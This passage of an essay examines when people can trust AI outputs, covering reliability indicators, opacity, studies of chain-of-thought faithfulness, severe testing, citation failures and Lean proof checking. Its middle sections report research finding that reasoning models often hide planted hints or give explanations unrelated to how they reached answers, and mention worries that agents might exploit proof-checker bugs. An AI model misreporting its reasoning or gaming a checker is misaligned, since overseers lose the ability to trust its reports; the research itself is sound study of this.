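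Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that Peter Richardson's team used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to look for existing drugs that might help patients. It picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. On technical performance, the system's search method had a good record on graphs like the one it searched. On scientific practice, the graph linked diseases, genes and drugs using published research. It showed that baricitinib acts on proteins that help the virus enter cells and on others involved in inflammation, while rival drugs acted only on one of the entry proteins.

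The social indicator changed how far people should rely on the result. Other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted this. Durán reports that further laboratory tests supported the drug and concludes that the system remained reliable except for patients with poor immunity.

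The example shows that indicators can support an output for some patients and not others. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because the graph let Richardson's team see much of the case for the drug. Durán also imagines a version of the system that picks baricitinib from patterns in data alone, with no medical theory built in. He thinks researchers should believe that system only after they have related its suggestion to what is known about COVID-19 and run clinical trials. Those trials would be direct evidence about the drug, and would be just as good if the drug had been chosen at random.

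Durán contrasts BenevolentAI with a system that had little to support it besides excellent test results. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a model to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It had an AUC of 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of ranking a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original model had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

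That difference may have nothing to do with crime. Durán makes the same objection as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, that no science links faces to criminality, and adds that technical performance cannot make up for this. He is right, but the case also supports his opponents' view, because we can raise the objection only if we know that the model used only faces. In a footnote, Durán accepts that a supporter of explainable AI could use an explanation of the model to make a similar point.

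Computational reliabilism gives evaluators a useful list of indicators to ask about, but Durán acknowledges that he has no general rule for weighing them or settling conflicts between them.

### Cases the tests did not cover

A system that did well in every test may still be used on a case unlike any in the tests. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, by Durán's account, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a Danish hospital still could not assume that the American results applied to its own patients, which is the reference class problem again.

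Humphreys raised a more radical objection in a 2020 talk. He argued that one egregious error can be enough to stop people treating a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans and makes ten mistakes, including missing a tumour that any medical student would have seen. The error rate is still 0.1%. But a program that had learned to recognise tumours should not have missed that one, so the mistake is evidence that it had learned something else. Humphreys is right about errors of this kind, but an error that is serious only because of its consequences, such as missing a tiny tumour that later kills the patient, is much weaker evidence about what the program has learned.

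Durán's replies depend on the cause of the error. If the cause was a random fault, such as a rare miscalculation, the error will probably not recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, and the program keeps its reputation for reliability. If the same serious error recurs, something is systematically wrong. If conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending reliance on the program only where the change affects it. For example, face recognition software that worked well before the pandemic may fail on people in surgical masks, so users should stop relying on it for masked faces until someone fixes it, but they can keep using it for everyone else.

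These replies work best after somebody has noticed the problem. Durán discusses NarxCare, software that American doctors use to judge whether a patient may be misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. The people who assessed the software had not allowed for this, and Durán concedes that such gaps are hard to deal with technically. He recommends that doctors check critical outputs against the patient's history, but admits that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the software. A doctor who could see which prescriptions had raised Kathryn's score might have spotted the mistake in seconds.

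Testing only the system can also miss mistakes people make when reading its outputs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose screen might display "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that assessment should cover the whole process that ends in a person's belief, so the same system can be reliable for experts but not for beginners.

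### Who checks the checks

Reliability indicators need support of their own. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts by placing households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation, however well the rest of it works. Trust therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) lists the transmission of warrant as one of the theory's three main problems.

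The same regress applies to every other source of knowledge, since a laboratory must check a thermometer with another instrument. A hospital can gather evidence about a scanner without ending the regress, by comparing its results with biopsies, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the patient. Biopsies depend on microscopes and trained people, so they can also be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong about the same patients for the same reasons as the scanner. The objection is much stronger when the only evidence for a system is the seller's report of its own tests, because a flaw in the seller's data could affect both the system and the report.

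Most people cannot run such checks themselves. A scientist who uses a colleague's measurements usually trusts the colleague to have made them properly. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI tools create a problem for the widely accepted view that scientific knowledge depends on networks of such trust. Schmidt and Blatt would leave much of the checking to certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards. People must then trust the certifier, but this is still an improvement if outsiders can examine its methods and expose its mistakes.

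### High stakes

How reliable a system must be depends partly on what happens when it is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt use a well-known philosophical example in which someone sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to make a deposit on Saturday instead, remembering that the bank is usually open then. That memory is good enough if missing the deposit would lead to a small fine, but if missing it would be disastrous, the person should check the opening hours. Philosophers dispute whether the higher stakes change what the person knows or only what they should do.

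Smart and colleagues think some uses also need moral justification, which no level of accuracy can provide. They discuss COMPAS, a system that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A high score may keep a person in prison longer, and Smart and colleagues argue that this person must be able to contest the decision and hold somebody responsible for it. They propose surrounding the model with human procedures that make this possible.

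This is a good reason to have such procedures, but not to think that any particular score is wrong. Opacity also doesn't explain all of Smart and colleagues' concerns. They complain that a prisoner cannot give the model new information that might lower the score. But a prisoner who had recently recovered from an addiction would have the same complaint about a one-page table that awarded points for age and past convictions, even though anyone could read it.

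### What opacity hides

Durán and Formanek are right that people can be justified in relying on a process they can't follow, although, as their critics point out, following it would often reveal something important. The most defensible position is therefore that opacity is not itself undercutting evidence but can hide such evidence, so people need to look harder for it elsewhere.

Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict each patient's risk from pneumonia, including one made of rules that people could read. Under one rule, asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma received more intensive care, but using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate and had probably learned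 the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the network. The researchers decided against using the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they didn't know about.

The rule made the model's predictions a less reliable guide to who needed care, whether or not anyone could read it. Being able to read the rule only allowed the researchers to discover the problem.

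Suppose a hospital is comparing two programs that did equally well on the same test scans. It knows that one in ten programs with such results relies on a shortcut, such as a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images. Engineers can read the first program, and they find no shortcut in it. Their inspections catch 80% of shortcuts and raise no false alarms. Out of 100 such programs, engineers would find no shortcut in 92, which are the 90 that have none and two whose shortcut they missed. The chance that the first program has a shortcut therefore falls from 10% to about 2%.

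Nobody can read the second program, so the chance that it uses a shortcut stays at 10%. Its opacity gives the hospital no reason to raise that figure, which was based on the test results alone, but the hospital needs another way to lower it. It could run the program on scans from a different hospital. If 80% of programs with shortcuts would fail that test and all programs without them would pass, a pass would also reduce the chance to about 2%.

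Opacity also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Investigators found that software from the earlier Ariane 4 had tried to store a number too large for the space available. The software had a good record on the old rocket but couldn't handle the new one's flight path. The investigators could find the faulty step because people had written the program. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, says that when deep learning fails, people can't tell whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment. This makes it harder to know which other outputs to distrust.

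Opacity can be a reason for doubt in two situations. If nobody has tested a system, users who can't inspect it may have no grounds for relying on it. Secrecy can also be evidence of a fault if the owner could easily publish the test results and would benefit from good ones. Neither point applies to a system that independent evaluators have tested thoroughly on similar cases, even if nobody understands its weights.

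Schmidt and Blatt add that outside checks work better when the people running them know something about the design. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists a system's main parts, how they interact, and the problems the developers expect. It would suggest where to look for errors, though it would not explain how the system reached a particular output. The rescue robot, for example, maps radiation, but its designers built it to detect solid sources, so radioactive gas or liquid might not appear on the map. A police officer entering a contaminated laboratory needs to know about that limit, but not how the software draws the map.

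## What a model's stated reasoning shows

People can seldom tell from a language model's weights why it gave an answer, but many models write out their reasons in plain language. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives a medical example. A model is given the case of a 61-year-old man who, two weeks earlier, had a cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. It notes a net-like discolouration on his feet, a kidney injury and a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. It concludes that loose cholesterol is blocking his small blood vessels.

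A doctor can judge these steps as an argument by checking whether the findings are correct and whether they support the diagnosis. Where the argument came from doesn't matter for this check, just as a proof can be valid even if its author guessed the answer first and found the proof later.

The steps can also serve as a report of how the model reached its diagnosis. If the eosinophil count led the model to its answer, the doctor can expect a different answer for a similar patient with a normal count. If the model would have given the same answer with a normal count, the report is unfaithful and will mislead the doctor about the next patient.

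A faithful report of a model's reasoning can also be a bad argument for its answer. "I chose B because the user seemed to want B" may be accurate, but it is no reason to believe B. Researchers do not always distinguish between these two uses of stated reasoning, as a report and as an argument. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

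### When a step is wrong

Suppose the doctor discovers that the eosinophil count came from another patient. The model's argument has lost a premise, but the man's skin, kidneys and recent procedure may still support the diagnosis. Even if that evidence is too weak, he may still have the condition. Nor does the discovery show that the wrong count led the model to the diagnosis, since it might have given the same answer without it.

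The doctor's next step depends on why they believed the diagnosis. If the argument persuaded them, they should ask whether the remaining findings would have persuaded them on their own. If they were relying on the model's record, they should now consider its record in cases where its reasoning contained a mistake. If the model is right less often in those cases, the doctor should be less confident, whether or not such mistakes cause the wrong diagnoses.

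A model's reasoning can be biased even when a reader finds no mistake in it. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to discuss next. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge these choices while the text stays plausible. For example, a model's reasoning might dwell on the gaps in a woman's CV and pass over similar gaps in a man's. Every sentence could be true and neither assessment would contain a logical error, so a reader would have to compare the two to see the bias.

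### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method gives the right answer, but the researchers found that the model had not used it.

The researchers had traced the internal activity that led to the answer, and it followed a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel pathway used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The researchers explain that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, which describe how people add.

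The school method still proves that 36 + 59 = 95, so a user who checks it has excellent reason to believe the answer. But it would do little to help someone predict which sums Claude would get wrong. Claude wrote this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show whether steps written before an answer are more faithful.

### Planting a hint

One widely used test of such steps is to plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights are public and whose training rewarded them for working through problems in writing. The procedure has four steps:

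1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint appeared to change the answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did little to predict it. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for hints supposedly taken from a stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. In some cases, the model may have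 switched to the hinted option by chance, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

The results also depend on which text the evaluator reads. Reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026) searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where models had followed one. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because the search counted words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. But the gap is large, and most users of closed models can't see the thinking text because companies hide it (*Capable yet Parsimonious*, 2026).

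### What counts as disclosure

In a similar hint test that Anthropic ran in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two judges used different standards.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much the standard matters by applying three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 69.7%. In cases involving the professor's opinion, the combined method found disclosure in 97.3% and Claude in 53.9%. The method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by the combined method and seventh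 by Claude's judgement.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model discloses a hint just by mentioning it. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C, then derives C from the principles of chemistry. A phrase search counts this as disclosure. A stricter judge may not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. The mention is enough for a user who wants a warning, since they can ask again without including the professor's opinion. An evaluator who hopes to learn the causes of an answer from the text alone needs the stricter standard.

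Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count reports as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model does many computations in parallel, so any account of them in ordinary sentences must omit some. When a hint test flagged chains of thought as unfaithful, other measures rated more than half of them faithful in some models. Allowing models more computation when they answered raised disclosure of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

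Leaving something out is different from misreporting it. But a hint test covers only cases where the hint seems to have changed the answer, so the missing item was probably decisive. A doctor who gives five reasons for prescribing a drug but omits a payment from its manufacturer has left out what the patient most needs to know. Lack of space doesn't explain all the omissions, because Anthropic found that the chains of thought that omitted a hint were on average much longer than those that disclosed it.

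This can happen without a planted hint. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose central claim contradicted what the models had learned, and the models often changed the claim. When GPT-4o did so, it most often discussed the document's structure or style in its reasoning without addressing whether the claim was true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, so a reader could at least have seen what had gone wrong.

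### Deleting steps

Hint tests look for what the reasoning leaves out. Basu and Chakraborty instead test whether the steps a model did write affect its answer. They split the reasoning into sentences and delete one. Then they show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and record whether its answer changes. After doing this for every sentence, they calculate *necessity*, the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer. They also show the model the question with each step alone. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that produce the original answer by themselves. The two combine into one score:

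score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose the reasoning has six steps. Deleting either of two steps changes the answer, and only one of the six is enough by itself to recover it. The score is the share of steps the model needs times the share that are not enough alone, which is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. A score near 1 means that the model needs nearly every step and that almost none is enough alone.

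Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 frontier models on up to six tasks. These are some of their results for school mathematics problems:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 91.3% | 5.7% |

Deleting a step from Claude Opus 4.6's stated reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time on 486 medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write "decorative" reasoning, which has little to do with how they reach their answers.

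One of the researchers' examples suggests a less damning explanation, which is that a model may keep its answer because its remaining reasons still support it. Several models had to say whether a review containing the words "very, very slow" was positive or negative. GPT-5.4 gave several reasons for "negative" and kept that answer whichever one the researchers deleted. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to "positive" when they deleted the step about "very, very". By this test MiniMax's reasoning is more genuine, even though GPT-5.4's behaviour is more sensible, since a person with four good reasons for thinking a review negative should not change their mind when someone crosses out one of them.

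Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on such reviews would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, an absurd number. The reply fails because two routes are enough. If either of two sets of steps leads to "negative", deleting any one step leaves the other set intact, so necessity is zero.

Kimi-K2.5's written steps are hard to dismiss as decoration, because the model solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps. Yet deleting a step hardly ever mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and think that writing steps helps but their particular content doesn't. But there are other possible explanations. A later step often repeats the result of an earlier one, so a model that reads "12 + 5 = 17" no longer needs the step that produced the 12. The model also sees the whole problem during each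 test and may redo the missing work.

High necessity is ambiguous too, because it can come from an error in the test. A faulty program for reading answers at first gave Claude Opus 73% necessity and 27% accuracy on sorting news articles by topic. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, the figures were 3.5% and 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final results on that task, 76% necessity and 36% accuracy, are close to Claude's faulty ones. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's results to real mistakes by the model, but that explanation needs checking.

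They also conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes reasoning faithful, because o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had this training and scored highly. But Grok-4's developer has not said how it trained the model, and they classed Grok-4 as lacking this training partly because it scored badly. They cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

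*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested a measure of how far a model's answer probabilities shift when researchers delete its reasoning. The probabilities should have shifted more for the more faithful of two models, but they shifted less. A deletion test is therefore good evidence of whether an answer depends on a particular sentence during the test, but weak evidence of how the model first reached that answer.

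### Reading internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it has an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity just before the first word of reasoning and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the final answer from that activity. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, the probes ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 98% of the time.

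The activity might merely correlate with the answer, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing it. Pushing the activity towards "yes" or "no" while a model wrote often flipped its answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model had reasoned correctly from a true statement about Lionel Messi, but after the push towards "yes" it wrote that he was a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A reader could have caught both kinds of error by checking the argument, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

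A model that can answer a question before writing out its reasoning may still change its answer if that reasoning contains a mistake. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

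In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into patterns roughly corresponding to concepts. In five open models, removing the concepts common to both ways of answering made the answer much less probable, while removing other concepts at random had almost no effect. So even when a model could have answered directly, its reasoning drew on concepts that mattered to that answer. But the written reasoning didn't always mention those concepts, and a large overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared concepts mattered.

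### Harder tasks

The best evidence that models use their written steps comes from problems they can't solve without those steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why such problems must exist for transformers, the design behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can compute before it produces a token. Writing a token lets the model feed a result back into the first layer and continue from there. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

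Cox and colleagues' results fit this account. Writing out reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%, but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. The probes were also much worse at predicting the deduction answers in advance, as expected if the models worked those answers out while writing. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar effect using reviews they wrote to mix praise and criticism. Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% on reviews with one clear signal to 35% on the mixed ones.

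METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a story about the model's thinking. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that most safety analyses don't need a record of every step. Similarly, you can learn a lot from an accountant's rough working even if the accountant did some sums in their head.

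Even on a hard question, a model's report of its reasoning may be unfaithful. Anthropic's hint test found that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the argument about transformers, because a model given a planted answer doesn't have to work the problem out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds that a model may need its written steps to reach an answer while some other influence bypasses them. Suppose a model can recommend a treatment only by working through a patient's test results in writing. The patient's age could still change the recommendation without appearing in the text. Showing that the model needed its written steps wouldn't rule this out.

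The amount that models must write down also changes as they improve. *Capable yet Parsimonious* describes using a custom tool to get closed models to write out their intermediate reasoning. With this tool, GPT-6 Astra appeared to work out elementary steps internally and write out only the crucial ones. If so, readers can still check the crucial steps, but a mistake in an elementary step may not appear in the text.

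## Tests of a single claim

Users can test an answer without reading the reasoning behind it. They can look up its sources, run a proof through a checking program, ask the question again, or compare the answer with the model's other answers. Passing such a test is good evidence only if a false answer would probably have failed it.

### Severity

Deborah Mayo's severity requirement has two conditions (*Severe Testing*, 2025). The claim must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that the agreement would have been worse if the claim were false. When a sailor on the Vincennes found no airliner in the flight schedule, the claim that the plane was a fighter met only the first condition.

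Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims and 900 of them are true, so a claim picked at random is 90% likely to be true. A check passes 95% of the true claims and rejects 80% of the false ones. It passes 855 true claims and 20 false ones, so a claim that passes is about 98% likely to be true. A weaker check passes just as many true claims but rejects only 20% of the false ones. It passes 80 false claims, so a pass raises the probability only to about 91%.

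A failure is also weaker evidence against a claim when the check is weak. A claim that fails the strong check is 36% likely to be true (45 out of 125), but one that fails the weak check is 69% likely to be true (45 out of 65), so the user should investigate before rejecting it.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo writes that claims may be "probable" but "terribly tested". A chatbot that says tomorrow's flight to Madrid will land safely is almost certainly right, even if it has no information about the plane, but it hasn't tested the claim as an engineer does by inspecting the engines. Mayo gives a hypothesis a starting probability only in special cases, where that probability is based on an actual frequency. AI outputs are often such a case, because an evaluator can count how many of a system's past claims were true.

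A check with a good average record can still be useless against a particular kind of error. Suppose 80 of 100 false claims contain arithmetic mistakes and the other 20 rely on outdated facts. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator could expose 80% of the false claims, but it can't detect an outdated tax rate. This is why Mayo holds that good performance over many cases is necessary but not sufficient for severity.

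People can also weaken a good check by repeating it until they get the result they want. Suppose a user runs the strong check and, whenever the claim fails, tries a similar check, up to five in all. If the checks' errors are independent, 67% of false claims will pass at least one. A claim that passes is then about 93% likely to be true, instead of 98% with a single check. Searching until one web page agrees with a chatbot has much the same effect.

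Comparing a claim with a single rival is often a weak test too. Mayo discusses an example from her critics in which someone sees one white swan. The sighting refutes the theory that all swans are black, so it favours the theory that 90% are white. But it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% are white. Similarly, a diagnosis may fit a patient's symptoms better than the one alternative a doctor considered and still be wrong.

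### Checking the sources

Suppose a chatbot says that a drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30% and cites a clinical trial. The reader should find out whether the trial exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is any good. A real trial may have found the 30% reduction only in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Or it may have found the reduction across all its patients, but studied only 40 people.

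Looking up the titles was enough to expose the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. This test is much weaker for a chatbot that takes its links from a live web search. Most of those pages exist whether or not they support the answer, so the reader has to open the page and look for the supporting passage.

In 2025, several groups measured how often AI tools' citations failed. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Journalists who assessed about 3,000 AI answers to news questions for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy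 problems in 20%. In medicine, Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made when it could search the web.

The figures differ so much partly because tracing an excerpt to its exact web address is harder than summarising the news. Companies have since replaced most of these systems, so current chatbots may fail at different rates, but the same types of failure are still worth looking for.

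A real source that supports the claim may still be unreliable. In a study reported in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three. A reader who checked only whether the paper contained the claim would have missed the retraction, which the journal's page would usually have shown.

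If the source doesn't support the claim, the reader has only undercutting evidence, so the drug may still work as well as the chatbot says. A source check also can't reveal what the chatbot left out. If five good trials found no benefit and one found a 30% reduction, a link to that trial will pass all three parts of the check. The reader will find the other five only by searching for evidence against the claim.

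### Checking a proof by computer

A mathematician who reads a 200-page proof may overlook a mistake on page 140. Lean, the formal language that AxiomProver uses, avoids this by breaking an argument into steps so small that a program within Lean, called the kernel, can check each one. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, which makes this a very severe test of whether an argument is valid.

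OpenAI's release of mathematics papers shows why such a test is useful. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (for example, writing +x instead of −x). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Lean would have caught the error if someone had translated the argument faithfully, because the next step would not have followed.

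None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Papers with code are probably more reliable, but the withdrawals are weak evidence of this, because all three came from a single mistake, which could easily have fallen by chance among the papers without code, the larger group.

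For papers without code, it helps to know how many problems the model attempted. Suppose a company's model tries 1,000 problems and solves 100. For 5% of the other 900, it writes a proof with an error that nobody notices. The company releases 145 papers, of which 45 are wrong. If the model had solved 100 problems out of 200, the same rate among the unsolved problems would have produced only five wrong papers. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has published statistics on how many problems were attempted.

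#### What Lean verifies

"Checked in Lean" can mean several things. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

1. **Look for the tick marks.** Two blue ticks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof, given everything the file imports. An imported file may still contain a gap.
2. **List the assumptions.** Authors can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and Lean then treats the missing result as an assumption. A command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including those in imported files. A finished proof should normally need only three standard ones.
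3. **Replay the proof.** A separate tool sends the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches code that adds a theorem without having the kernel check it.
4. **Compare the proof with a trusted statement.** Someone trustworthy writes the theorem in a separate file. A program called comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem, using only permitted assumptions. It runs the code in isolation, so the code can't tamper with the result, and can have several independently written kernels check the proof.

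The reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious. So if a company announces that its model's proof "compiles in Lean", a mathematician can reasonably ask which of these checks the proof has passed.

Someone also has to be able to run the code. In September 2026 Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

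#### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and a bad enough one would let it accept a false theorem. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. His team published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Some people also worried that an AI model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

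Lean's developers responded by supplying more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. The Rust version is very unlikely to be affected by the same bug. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

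"Lean has had bugs" is a fair challenge to a proof that only one kernel has checked, especially if the proof uses a feature that had a bug. Once several independent kernels have accepted the proof, the challenge is little better than saying "it could be wrong".

#### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

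aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a, b and c can all be 0. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the statement excluded 0 but accidentally required a and b to be equal. The theorem would then be only that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which a student can prove in a few lines. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the tick marks might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

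An expert can spot such a mistake in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has definitions that human experts have checked, but it doesn't cover all of mathematics. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In November 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest ones.

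Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This argument has some merit, although it sounds circular. If a wrong definition had dropped one group from the list, the theorem would have been false and no proof would have passed. The proof is a weaker test of the opposite mistake. If a definition were so loose that it covered extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

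Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the one in the paper's title. Xena reports that of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who took the code as support for the main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time. This is no reason to think that those 38 theorems are false. Buzzard points out that nobody had yet done all the checks, but he has no reason to expect the remaining ones to fail.

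### Asking the question again

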